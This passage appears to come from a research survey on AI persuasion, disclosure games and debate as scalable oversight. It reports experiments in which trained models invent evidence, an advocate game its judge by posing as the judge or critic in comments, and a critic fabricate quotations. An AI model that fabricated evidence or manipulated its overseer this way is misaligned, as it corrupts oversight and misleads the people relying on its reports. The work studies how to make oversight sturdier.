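A more direct approach is to build the incentive into the training. Cheng and You (2025) did this in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, using claims from debate websites and other collections of arguments. The sender tried to raise a receiver's support for a claim on a seven-point scale, with either one message or three rounds of conversation. Without this training, DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest sender tested, raising support by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. Reinforcement learning raised the three-round gain of a much smaller Llama model from 0.21 to 0.38 points.

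This game is closer to cheap talk, although Cheng and You present it as a test of Bayesian persuasion. It lacks an essential feature of Bayesian persuasion, because the senders wrote each message after learning the details of the case and the receiver never saw a reporting rule that the sender had committed to.

The receivers also seem to have been more trusting than the theory assumes. With a single message, the small Llama model, before its training, had no effect on one receiver but moved another, Mistral-7B, by 1.21 points on a seven-point scale. A judge who uses Bayes' rule and expects one-sided arguments may change its mind in particular cases, but its beliefs should not move in the sender's favor on average. Such a coarse scale could still produce a small shift, but a shift of more than a point suggests that Mistral took the arguments largely at face value. Most of the claims were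 matters of opinion, so the experiment can't show whether persuasion led to better or worse decisions.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used cases from criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each case had a fixed record of evidence, which makes false claims easier to identify. Two small Qwen models played the prosecutor, and a larger Qwen model played a juror who reported a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's training reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

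With a juror who began at a 10% probability of conviction, the smaller prosecutor raised that probability by 49 points before training and by 86 points after training, to an average of 96%. Training also increased the evidence it invented from about one claim per case to more than six. In this experiment, the prosecutor invented more when it trained with this skeptical juror than when it trained with one who began at 50%.

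The habit also carried over to games that the models had not trained on, in which they played a house seller and a nutritionist. The larger of the two models more than doubled its number of fabricated claims in these games. Nothing in them affected the model's reward, so the increase reflects a tendency acquired in training, which an experiment that only states a payoff in the prompt can't reveal. But these games were still about persuasion, and it is unclear how far the habit would carry over when a model is only explaining an answer.

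Before this training, the juror's view had shifted more when the prosecutor misrepresented evidence, invented it or pressed the juror to change its mind, but also when the prosecutor argued logically. Wei and colleagues point out that the reward didn't distinguish between these tactics, so training could strengthen whichever was easiest to find. The best remedy they tested combined instructions about acceptable methods, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonesty. The penalty works like the lying costs in Kartik's model, and it requires someone who can recognize a false claim during training.

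### When the sender believes its own inventions

Some of the invented evidence was not deliberate. Wei and colleagues took claims that the prosecutor had made up and asked the model whether each was a true fact about the case. They asked either in a separate conversation or during the trial, just before the model had made the claim. As training went on, the inventions became easier to spot, but the model became worse at spotting them. It also made more mistakes when asked during the trial than in a separate conversation.

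A model trained to persuade recognizes fewer of its errors as training continues, so it can end up admitting a smaller share of its wrong answers even if it never intends to hide one. Wei and colleagues also found that making the model better at detecting fabrications did not reliably make it more honest.

### A judge that never learns

The receivers in these training experiments didn't learn from experience. Cheng and You kept the receiver's weights fixed while they trained the sender, and Wei and colleagues trained only the prosecutor. The judge in the theory would learn to discount the prosecutor's evidence, but a juror whose weights are fixed can't, so the prosecutor kept being rewarded for inventing evidence.

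The experiments therefore show what training does to a sender when the judge doesn't adapt, which may be realistic where customers are slow to notice a change. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which studies models trained to compete for sales, votes and attention, argues that such simulations would accurately represent a market in which AI agents both buy and sell. But a company whose buying agent kept losing money would have a reason to replace it.

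In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the same Qwen model served as both the juror and the auditor that identified the invented evidence. As a juror, it became almost certain of guilt after hearing claims that it could recognize as invented when asked to check for inventions. Its weakness as a judge therefore seems to have come partly from the task it was given. An AI judge might resist such a sender better if it had to compare each claim with the record before giving a verdict.

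## Do people discount explanations as much as the theory requires?

The AI juror in the last section became almost certain of guilt after hearing claims that it could recognize as invented. The judge in cheap-talk and disclosure models never makes that mistake, because it knows the sender's strategy and allows for it. Some of the theory's more reassuring results depend on the judge doing this, including the result that an explanation can't hurt a lone judge who is free to ignore it. Whether they hold for real judges depends on how much people discount what an interested party tells them.

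### The loss from taking the AI at its word

Suppose the AI in the running example, which is right 60% of the time, endorses every answer it gives. A judge who believes every endorsement accepts every answer and earns an average of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 per answer, which is less than the 0 they would earn by ignoring the AI and rejecting everything.

Credulity does no damage while the AI is fairly candid. If the AI endorses a share q of its wrong answers, a credulous judge earns exactly as much as a judge who uses Bayes' rule, as long as q is at most 3/4. Above that, the Bayesian judge stops accepting endorsed answers, while the credulous judge keeps accepting them at a loss. Always accepting endorsed answers also gives the AI no reason to stay candid.

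Being somewhat skeptical may not help. Suppose the judge thinks the AI endorses 70% of its wrong answers when it endorses all of them. The judge's belief after an endorsement is then 0.68, just above the 2/3 needed to accept, so this judge also accepts everything and loses the full 0.2. Because the judge can only accept or reject, discounting the AI's endorsement has no effect unless the discount is large enough to change the decision.

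When the AI can prove its claims, credulous judges can also make things worse for careful ones. In the earlier example with four checks, the AI either shows a log of how many checks its program passed or says nothing, and unraveling leads every AI with at least one pass to show the log. Now suppose that six in ten judges take silence to mean the average total, 2, and that the AI can't tell which judges these are. If an AI with one pass stays silent, the credulous judges estimate 2 and the careful ones 0.5, for an average of 1.4. Showing the log would get it only 1, so it stays silent, and the careful judges can no longer tell one pass from none.

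### How people read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested almost exactly this game. In each round, a computer drew a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to the sender. The sender could report the number truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. In the main sessions, 324 participants each played 45 rounds.

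In theory, senders should report every number above 1, and receivers should assume that an unreported number is a 1. The senders reported about 95% of the 4s and 5s and around 80% of the 3s, but only 42% to 50% of the 2s. Hiding a 2 was profitable because receivers who saw no report guessed too high.

After each round, some participants learned only what the sender had reported. When the sender was silent, these receivers guessed 2.24 on average if they kept the same role throughout and 2.28 if roles changed at random. The hidden numbers in those rounds averaged 1.73 and 1.80. A receiver who drew no conclusion from silence would have guessed 3, so both groups made about 60% of the correction they should have made. In another version, with numbers from 1 to 10, receivers made about 72% of the correction.

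So people become suspicious when a sender says nothing, but less than the theory requires. They were still more suspicious than the language models in the last section that drew almost no conclusion from omitted facts, although silence gave less reason for suspicion in the models' game.

After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues asked the receivers how often senders had reported each number. Receivers estimated that senders had reported 2s about 27% to 32% of the time, well below the true rate, so they attributed too many silences to 2s and too few to 1s. Their guesses during the game fitted these beliefs, so their mistake was mainly in misjudging the senders, even though many of them had played the sender role well themselves.

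Higher stakes made little difference. The fixed-role participants played one more round for ten times the usual payoff, against a computer that repeated an earlier opponent's choice. Receivers lost 9.3% of the best payoff they could expect, compared with 10.5% before, and the difference was not significant.

### What people learn from being wrong

Immediate feedback worked much better. A third group learned the true number after every round. In the last 15 rounds, their guesses after silence averaged 1.50 and the hidden numbers averaged 1.46, so the error had almost disappeared. Participants who guessed too high tended to guess lower the next time.

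A summary of the same facts had no such effect. After round 45, Jin and colleagues showed participants how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number. Among participants who had received no feedback until then, the average guess about a withheld number went from 2.13 to 2.17 over the next five rounds, although the withheld numbers averaged only about 1.6.

An earlier section suggested that a judge could learn how far to trust an AI by measuring how often it admits its errors. This result suggests that people may use such measurements poorly, because a published table of error rates is more like the summary than like learning of mistakes one answer at a time. However, the participants had to work out the average hidden number themselves, and they might have responded better if someone had told them.

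People may also miss what an AI implies by proving one thing and not another. In the laboratory experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose either one or two attributes. When they could disclose two, they revealed more unfavorable information because they expected receivers to be more suspicious of whatever they left out, particularly if they disclosed only one. Receivers did not become more suspicious. An AI that proves its program is fast and says nothing about its security might therefore arouse less suspicion than it should.

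### How people read evidence that the sender has chosen

An AI asked for an explanation rarely stays silent, but it picks which of many true things to mention. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) compared how people handle hidden evidence and hand-picked evidence in one experiment. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. Each ball carried a letter from A to D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and in the yellow urn, 10% were As and 45% were Ds. The sender saw the urn's color and several balls drawn from it, and could show some of them to the receiver. The receiver then stated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the urn was red. The sender wanted that figure as high as possible, and the receiver did best by answering honestly.

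The experiment had 414 participants in six settings, which differed only in how many balls the sender drew and how many they could show. Everyone played 30 rounds, and the results below come from the last 15. "Overestimate" is how far the receivers' guesses exceeded the best possible guesses, given how senders behaved. The last two columns give the correlation between the urn's color and the guesses, first for a perfect reasoner who knew how senders behaved and then for the receivers.

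| Balls the sender could show | Balls drawn | Average overestimate | Correlation, perfect reasoner | Correlation, real receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.6 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 11.7 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 10.0 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.2 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 12.1 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

If the sender draws one ball and it is an A, the chance that the urn is red is 82%, and receivers who saw such a ball guessed 82 on average. If the sender draws 50 balls, even a yellow urn almost always yields an A. An A from a sender who always shows the best ball is therefore uninformative, and the right guess is 50, but receivers guessed 64. Some senders did not always show their best ball, which made an A slightly informative, and the paper's regression estimates imply a best guess of roughly 55.

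The receivers understood that a larger pool made good evidence less impressive, but they didn't adjust enough. In the four settings where the sender could pick, regressions comparing messages that looked equally good imply that receivers made between 64% and 80% of the correction they should have made. That is close to the figures for silence in Jin and colleagues' experiment.

They also responded too weakly to differences in quality between messages, so they tended to overestimate most when the evidence was weakest. A judge who does the same gives a poor explanation too much credit, even though a sender with plenty of material could have shown something better if the answer were good.

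Farina and colleagues found that receivers made errors of similar size after silence and after hand-picked evidence. But senders who could show every ball they had drawn kept back only about a third of them, while senders who had drawn more balls than they could show hand-picked almost every message, so selection distorted receivers' guesses more overall than silence did. Requiring senders to show as many balls as they could would have changed almost nothing in the second case, because they already did. By the same reasoning, requiring an AI to explain every answer would not affect how it chooses what to include.

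Asking for more evidence had mixed results. When senders drew 10 balls, raising the number they could show from one to three increased the receivers' correlation from 0.26 to 0.62. When they drew 50, the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.15, though the change was not significant. Farina and colleagues describe this kind of policy as always good for the receiver. That holds in their theory, but their data support it only when the pool of evidence senders choose from is not too large, and an AI that can write fifty arguments for an answer has a large pool.

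### Why feedback was not enough this time

After every round, these receivers learned the urn's color and saw all of the sender's balls, but they still guessed too high at the end. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, similar feedback nearly removed the error.

The difference may be due to how easy a mistake is to see. Someone who guesses 2.5 and learns that the number was 1 can see the error at once. But if someone guesses 64 when the right figure is 55, they see a red urn about half the time, and it takes many rounds to notice that red comes up less often than expected. An AI's answers are more like the urns, since each is either right or wrong. A judge who trusts them a little too much could keep doing so for a long time, even with full feedback.

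Human senders were also kinder to receivers than an AI might be. In the two settings the paper describes most fully, 9% and 17% of senders were what it calls deception-averse. They showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed poor ones when it was yellow, although this lowered their earnings. In the setting with 9%, they earned 32 points per round, compared with 60 for senders who played roughly as the theory predicts.

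A scrupulous minority of senders did not always pick the best ball, so the messages contained more information than the theory predicts. With one ball shown out of 50, a perfect reasoner could have achieved a correlation of 0.38 instead of the predicted 0.06. If every sender had picked the best ball and receivers had not adjusted, a guess of 64 would have been 14 points too high instead of about 9. Training an AI to get its explanations accepted would tend to remove such scruples, and copies of one model do not include a minority that keeps them.

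### Why most of the correction may not be enough

In the earlier example of a document with ten relevant passages, a supporting passage should raise the judge's belief from 0.60 to 0.86 if the judge found it at random, but only to 0.63 if the AI chose it. A judge who corrects only two-thirds of the way from 0.86 down to 0.63 ends up at about 0.70 and accepts the answer. Since the AI can find a supporting passage for 89% of its wrong answers, this judge loses about 0.11 per answer. The judge has to make at least 83% of the correction to reject these answers, as a perfect reasoner would.

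The averages in the experiments could also combine results from two kinds of people. Farina and colleagues show that a mixture of receivers who reason correctly and receivers who take everything at face value would produce the pattern they found. If two-thirds of judges corrected fully and the rest not at all, only the second group would lose 0.11, and the average loss would be about 0.04. An organization with this mixture of staff could improve its decisions by finding out who discounts properly. Finding this out wouldn't help if everyone made the same partial correction.

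Some theories assume that the judge makes no correction. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, study a receiver who just averages the evidence on display. They acknowledge that the experiments suggest people are somewhat skeptical, though not enough. In one of their examples, even a balanced display can mislead such a receiver. Four in five observations have the value 4 and the rest 9, so the true average is 5, but a display with equal numbers of each averages 6.5. An AI's list of three points for an answer and three against could mislead in the same way if nearly all the available points were against it.

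### Persuasion by AI

The senders in the laboratory experiments were students with a few balls to choose from. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared an AI with 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and had competed for nearly nine years on average. The debaters voted to choose the policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and each prepared for about eight paid hours. Their conversations shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. Conversations with the AI shifted attitudes by 4.6 points more (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

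These shifts don't prove that people discounted too little. Policy attitudes depend partly on values, and sensible people may change position after hearing better arguments than they expected. The debaters had also picked positions with good arguments behind them. The experiment measured only changes in attitude, so a judge can't learn from it whether the people who moved ended up closer to the truth.

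A judge needs to discount explanations more when the sender is better at finding persuasive material. In Farina and colleagues' experiment, when senders could show up to three balls, receivers overestimated by 5.2 points on average if the sender had drawn only three, and by 12.1 if the sender had drawn 50. If people also adjust too little as AI becomes more capable, their errors will grow as models improve.

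The 2024 experiment described in the section on cheap talk gives some evidence that people discount too little. Training a model on human approval led evaluators to misjudge more of its programs. A judge who allowed fully for the training would have become more suspicious of convincing programs, or at worst would have ignored how convincing they looked.

### How an explanation can help without adding information

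The same human limits that make explanations more dangerous are also, in many cases, the reason explanations can help at all. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider a decision-maker who already has the facts of a case and an AI's prediction, such as a physician with a chest X-ray and a computed risk score. A program calculates the explanation from those same facts and that prediction.

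A perfect reasoner provably gains nothing from an explanation that shows only what was already in the X-ray and the score, because it would have extracted that information itself. Offering the explanation therefore assumes that people don't make full use of the information they have. That assumption is often reasonable. For example, most people find it useful to be told that 91 is 7 × 13, which a perfect reasoner wouldn't need to be told.

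Guo and colleagues turn this into a way of testing explanations. They first ask how much better a perfect reasoner would do with the facts of each case than with only the overall odds. That gain is the most any explanation of those facts could add for someone who already knows the odds. They then estimate how much of the gain people miss when they decide without the explanation. Finally, they measure how much people's decisions improve when they see the explanation.

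They applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and they did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, participants judged whether product reviews were positive. Without help, they already achieved most of the accuracy that the available information allowed, and no type of explanation raised or lowered their accuracy by more than about two points.

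Highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points. The confidence intervals for the real and random highlights overlap heavily, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from which words were highlighted. Perhaps any highlighting made people read the review, or consider the AI's prediction, more carefully.

An explanation can also look valuable because people were making a simpler mistake without it. Suppose the credulous judge from the start of this section saw an explanation that led them to reject every answer. The judge's gain would rise from −0.2 to 0, so the explanation would appear to be worth 0.2. But the judge would gain just as much from being told that only 60% of the answers are correct and that rejecting them all is therefore better than accepting them all.

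People can also fail to use a good explanation. Guo and colleagues asked a language model, standing in for a human, to decide whether another model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations listed features of the other model's internal activity. Three features were enough for a perfect reasoner to come close to the best possible result, but they raised the stand-in's accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and five raised it by 4. A judge who distrusts explanations in general would also lose this kind of help.

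### When the help survives a misaligned AI

The explanations in this account come from a fixed procedure that gains nothing from acceptance, so it highlights words the same way whether the AI's prediction is right or wrong. An AI that writes its own explanation and gains from acceptance could point to whatever makes its answer look right. Whether that explanation still helps the judge depends on what evidence the AI has available to point to.

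Suppose the judge has a long document that settles whether each answer in the running example is correct. It contains a passage proving each correct answer, and no such passage for a wrong one. A perfect reasoner would read the document and earn 0.6 without any explanation. Searching alone, the judge finds half of the proofs, accepts the answers they prove, rejects the others and earns 0.3. If the AI points to the proof whenever there is one, the judge can confirm it and earns the full 0.6. An AI that cares only about acceptance will do this, because it gets the correct answers accepted.

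Suppose instead that the document contains, for each wrong answer, a passage that contradicts it, but nothing that proves the correct answers. The judge again finds half of these passages without help, accepts every answer it hasn't found a contradiction for, and earns 0.2. An honest AI could point to the remaining passages and raise this to 0.6. A misaligned AI never will, for the same reason that it withholds an input that crashes its program.

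The AI's explanation could even do harm by directing the judge to pages that look favorable. If the judge spent the available time on those pages and so found only one contradiction in ten, accepting the remaining answers would lose 0.12 on average. A judge who realized this would reject every answer and earn 0, which is less than the 0.2 available without the AI's guidance. The judge could keep the 0.2 by searching first and reading the explanation afterwards.

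These cases bear on a dispute about how explanations improve decisions. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the AI's recommendation. Guo and colleagues reply that this is too strict, because an explanation that verifies nothing can still be correlated with the truth, and people may find that correlation easier to use than the facts themselves. Even a statement of a model's overall accuracy, which is the same for every case, can help by prompting people to rely more on their own information when the model is unreliable.

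The reply holds for explanations generated by a fixed procedure. But an AI that chooses its own words can remove the correlation between its explanations and the correctness of its answers by writing the same things whether it is right or wrong. Its claims about its own accuracy are also cheap talk unless someone else measured it. For such an AI, Fok and Weld's condition is much closer to correct. Verification also has to be able to support the answer, as it did in the first document but could not in the second.

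## Does a second AI with opposed interests help the judge?

A misaligned AI will never point the judge to a passage that contradicts its answer, but a rival might. Suppose a second AI joins the running example. The first AI, the advocate, still gains 1 if the judge accepts its answer, and the second, the critic, gains 1 if the judge rejects it. Both AIs know whether the answer is correct, and the judge knows what each of them wants. How much the critic helps depends on whether it can show the judge anything the judge can check.

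### Two opposed AIs that can only talk

Suppose first that neither AI can prove anything. The advocate calls the answer correct and the critic calls it wrong. If the judge accepts the answer when they disagree, the advocate gains by lying about wrong answers, and if the judge rejects it, the critic gains by lying about correct ones.

The judge can't get around this by reading the messages more cleverly. The game is zero-sum, because whatever one AI gains the other loses, and neither AI's payoff depends on whether the answer is correct. In any equilibrium, consider a mixed debate in which the advocate argues as it does for a correct answer and the critic argues as it does against a wrong one. The acceptance rate in this debate can't be lower than the rate for correct answers, or the critic would use the same arguments against correct answers too. It also can't be higher than the rate for wrong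 answers, or the advocate would use its arguments for wrong answers too. So the judge can't accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. The same reasoning, with the advocate arguing as it does for a wrong answer and the critic as it does against a correct one, shows that the judge can't accept wrong answers more often either.

The judge therefore accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, as with a single AI that can only talk, and again earns 0. A longer debate doesn't help, because the proof also covers arguments that are complete plans for replying to whatever the other side says.

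In theory, two AIs that both want the answer accepted can help the judge more than two opponents can. Suppose each says whether the answer is correct, and the judge accepts only if both say it is. If the answer is wrong and one AI admits it, the other gains nothing by lying, because the judge will reject it anyway. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and the judge earns the full 0.6. Wolitzky calls this kind of arrangement "shooting the senders", because when the AIs disagree, the judge makes the decision they both dislike.

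He doubts that such equilibria are robust, and this one is fragile. Each AI would do better to call every answer correct if there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other would mistakenly call a wrong answer correct. Both would also gain by lying together, which two copies of the same model might well do. A judge who asks a second copy to confirm the first one's answer faces both problems.

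### Two AIs with different aims

Talk can be more useful when the two AIs' aims differ without being opposed. Suppose the judge has to estimate how likely a mathematical result is to be right and how new it is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One AI wants the first estimate to be 0.3 too high and the second to be accurate. The other wants the first to be accurate and the second to be 0.3 too high. In the earlier game with a single quantity, a bias of 0.3 ruled out any useful talk. In this game, the judge can ask each AI only about the quantity it wants estimated accurately, and both will tell the truth.

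Marco Battaglini proved in 2002 that a similar method works for almost any two biases, as Wolitzky explains. Suppose AI A wants both estimates to be 0.3 too high, and AI B wants only the first to be too high. The judge can ask B for the sum of the two quantities and A for the first quantity, then subtract to get the second. A can then raise one estimate only by lowering the other, which gains it nothing. B can change only the second estimate, which it wants to be accurate.

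The method fails when the two biases lie along the same line, which is always the case when the judge has only one quantity to estimate or when the two AIs want exactly opposite things. Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi later showed that full honesty can also fail when some combinations of reports are impossible, because an AI can then distort one report to allow a higher estimate elsewhere. The judge also has to know both biases. Still, a developer choosing reviewers for an AI's work might learn more from two that care about different things than from two with exactly opposite interests, if neither can prove what it says.

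### What evidence changes

In the earlier example with four checks, suppose the judge is credulous and estimates the average total, 2, whenever nobody shows the test log. With only an advocate, this judge overestimates every program that passed 0 or 1 checks. If the critic also has the log, the advocate shows it when the total is 3 or 4, and the critic shows it when the total is 0 or 1. When the total is 2, neither gains by showing it, and the judge's estimate is already right. The judge therefore estimates every total correctly without inferring anything from silence.

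Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved a general version in 1986, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. The result requires that, for every mistaken decision the judge might make, some informed party prefers the right decision and can prove the facts that support it. That party would come forward with the proof, so the judge would not end up making the mistaken decision. Competition between senders can therefore replace the skepticism that unraveling requires when there is only one sender.

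The condition is hard to meet, because someone must have proof in every case. Suppose again that half of the correct answers have a proof. With only an advocate, the judge accepts those answers and earns 0.3. Now add a critic that can prove the error in half of the wrong answers. Of every 100 answers, the advocate proves 30 and the critic refutes 20. The remaining 50 include 30 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so the judge's belief about each is still 0.60. The judge rejects them all and still earns 0.3. The critic helps only if it can refute at least 62.5% of the wrong answers. If it can refute 80%, the judge accepts every answer the critic doesn't refute and earns 0.44.

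### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Researchers have tested these ideas by comparing debate with consultancy. In a debate, two speakers argue for opposite answers to a question. In a consultancy, a single speaker argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time in most of these experiments.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories that the speakers could read but the judge could not. In each turn, speakers could include short quotations from the story, which the software highlighted so the judge knew they were genuine. The 19 participants took turns as speakers and judges, and most were members of New York University's debate team. In another version, GPT-4 argued in place of the human speakers.

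*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with language models as speakers. A program checked each quotation against the story, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. The table gives the share of questions that judges answered correctly. The figures from Khan and colleagues are for their most persuasive speakers.

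| Experiment | Speakers | Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 54% | 76% |

The judges' own knowledge explains little of this, since in 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates the judge began within five points of 50/50. Both consultancy and debate allowed quotations, so the difference between the two columns comes from having an opponent who could also quote.

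The judges' mistakes fit the theory of disclosure. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the human consultancies that misled the judge, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5%), but a consultant arguing for the wrong answer could leave out the passage that mattered, while in a debate the opponent had a reason to quote it. When judges got debates wrong, the most common problem, found in 46% of cases, was that the honest debater hadn't used important evidence.

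GPT-4 was a weak speaker. It used fewer quotations, often repeated them, and was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%), so an opponent could add little by exposing its dishonesty.

Khan and colleagues also measured how judges' accuracy changed as the speakers became more persuasive. They had a model write several arguments and kept whichever a second model rated most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters improved but less accurate as consultants improved, because the consultants gained more when arguing for wrong answers. If quotations limit what a liar can claim, searching for them more skillfully should help the side with more supporting text in the story.

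Adding an opponent helped the language-model judge more than it helped people. People answered 60% of questions correctly when given only the question, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate, so most of their gain came with a single speaker who was wrong half the time. The language model's accuracy was 48% with only the question, 54% with a consultant and 76% with a debate. One would expect this if the model was more credulous than people, since an opponent helps most when a judge can't discount what one side says.

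Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates in which the debaters can show verified evidence. They point out that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right, and a judge who had not read the original story could not tell.

### When the judge can see the problem

In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues had a weaker model judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate still beat consultancy, but by a smaller margin. When the debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

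The comparison with consultancy may also overstate the advantage of debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in the 2023 and 2024 experiments, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with debaters, and that the consultant was assigned the wrong answer half of the time. An ordinary AI argues for the answer it has reached, which may be right much more than half of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore let the consultant defend its own solution. In their version of debate, a critic read the solution and decided for itself whether to agree.

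The experiment used five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, with the stronger model in each pair as speaker and the weaker one as judge. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognizing correct and wrong solutions. Adding a critic, a second AI with interests opposed to the speaker's, raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as they did without the critic. The critic could give the judge something to check, such as an input on which the program failed.

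The pairs that improved were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In one of the other pairs, reviewers found that the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It had started summarizing the critic's opinion instead. A critic can therefore replace the judge's own checking as well as add to it. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat the two conditions as a hypothesis.

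The critic was free to agree, so this experiment is better evidence about independent checking than about opposed interests. An independent reader does seem to matter, since replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap on the programming tasks. Further rounds of rebuttal gave no benefit beyond the critic's first message.

### Training the critic to win

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, come closest to testing the game at the start of this section. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The advocate's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted its solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share, apart from penalties for format and length. Like the juror in the earlier experiment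 on persuasion, the judge did not learn during training.

Without a critic, the advocate learned to fool this judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments in which it pretended to be the judge or a critic. With a critic, peak accuracy was only about 2 points higher (74.7% compared with 72.6%), but the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The longer reliability matters because a developer who can't measure accuracy wouldn't know when to stop training.

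The critic behaved as the theory predicts. Its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it got no reward for confirming them. Its verdict had become cheap talk, so the judge could learn only from the steps it challenged. Some challenges identified real gaps in the solution, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

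Much of the benefit also depended on the judge's ability. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, so it was well placed to check a challenged step. When Kenton and colleagues weakened it by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the advocate reply undid part of the damage. The experiment that found no benefit from rebuttals may have differed because its critic had not been trained to win and had less reason to bluff.

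Opposed interests alone did not keep the game balanced. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, which persuaded this judge. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict it. Limits of up to 150 words worked here, but they would also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

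### Debates with nothing to check

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave judges no source text or verified quotations. Judges chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, once before reading a debate and again afterwards. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one for each statement, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

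People who read a debate (about 92, judging from the percentages) went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while people who questioned a consultant (about 80) went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its rise may be a return toward that level. Across this group and two others that read a debate and then discussed it, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. That is better than guessing, but the consultancy group is too small for a firm comparison.

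The zero-sum argument predicts no gain if the debaters are perfect strategists and the judges know nothing. But people know something about most subjects and can notice when a claim doesn't fit what they know. The debaters may also have argued less well for false statements. Carro and colleagues had to instruct them to keep to their assigned positions, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted toward a shared one. Judges can't rely on either source of help, since training debaters to win would make them better at defending falsehoods, and judges would know less about a more difficult subject.

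Confident verdicts were also less reliable in debates without quotations than in debates with them. Khan and colleagues found that people who were at least 75% confident after a debate with quotations were right 94% of the time. The people who judged debates without a text were right 74% of the time at the same cutoff. The two groups of questions differ in other ways, so the missing quotations may explain only part of the gap.

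Language-model judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had more room to lower their accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that change could be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Unlike the judge in the theory, some of these models apparently did worse after reading a debate because they abandoned correct answers in response to arguments they could not check.

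### Shared errors and unequal skill

A critic can refute only the errors it recognizes. Suppose correct answers have no proofs and the critic can prove any error it notices, but half of the wrong answers rest on mistakes that both AIs make. The critic won't refute those answers, so q in the first section's table is 1/2 and the judge can gain at most 0.2. If more than three-quarters of the wrong answers rested on shared mistakes, the critic would not help this judge.

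Two copies of one model are especially likely to share errors, though they don't share all of them. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems correctly classified 76% to 91% of proposed solutions. When critics were wrong, they mostly approved wrong solutions, as one would expect if the speaker and the critic tended to miss the same errors.

Using a different model as the critic would probably reduce this overlap, but one model might then argue better than the other. If the judge sided with the better arguer whichever answer it defended, the verdict would be no evidence about which answer is right. The judge can test for this by running the debate twice, with the AIs switching sides the second time. If the same AI wins both times, skill decided the result. The judge has some reason to trust an answer that wins both times, although that answer may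 just be easier to argue for.

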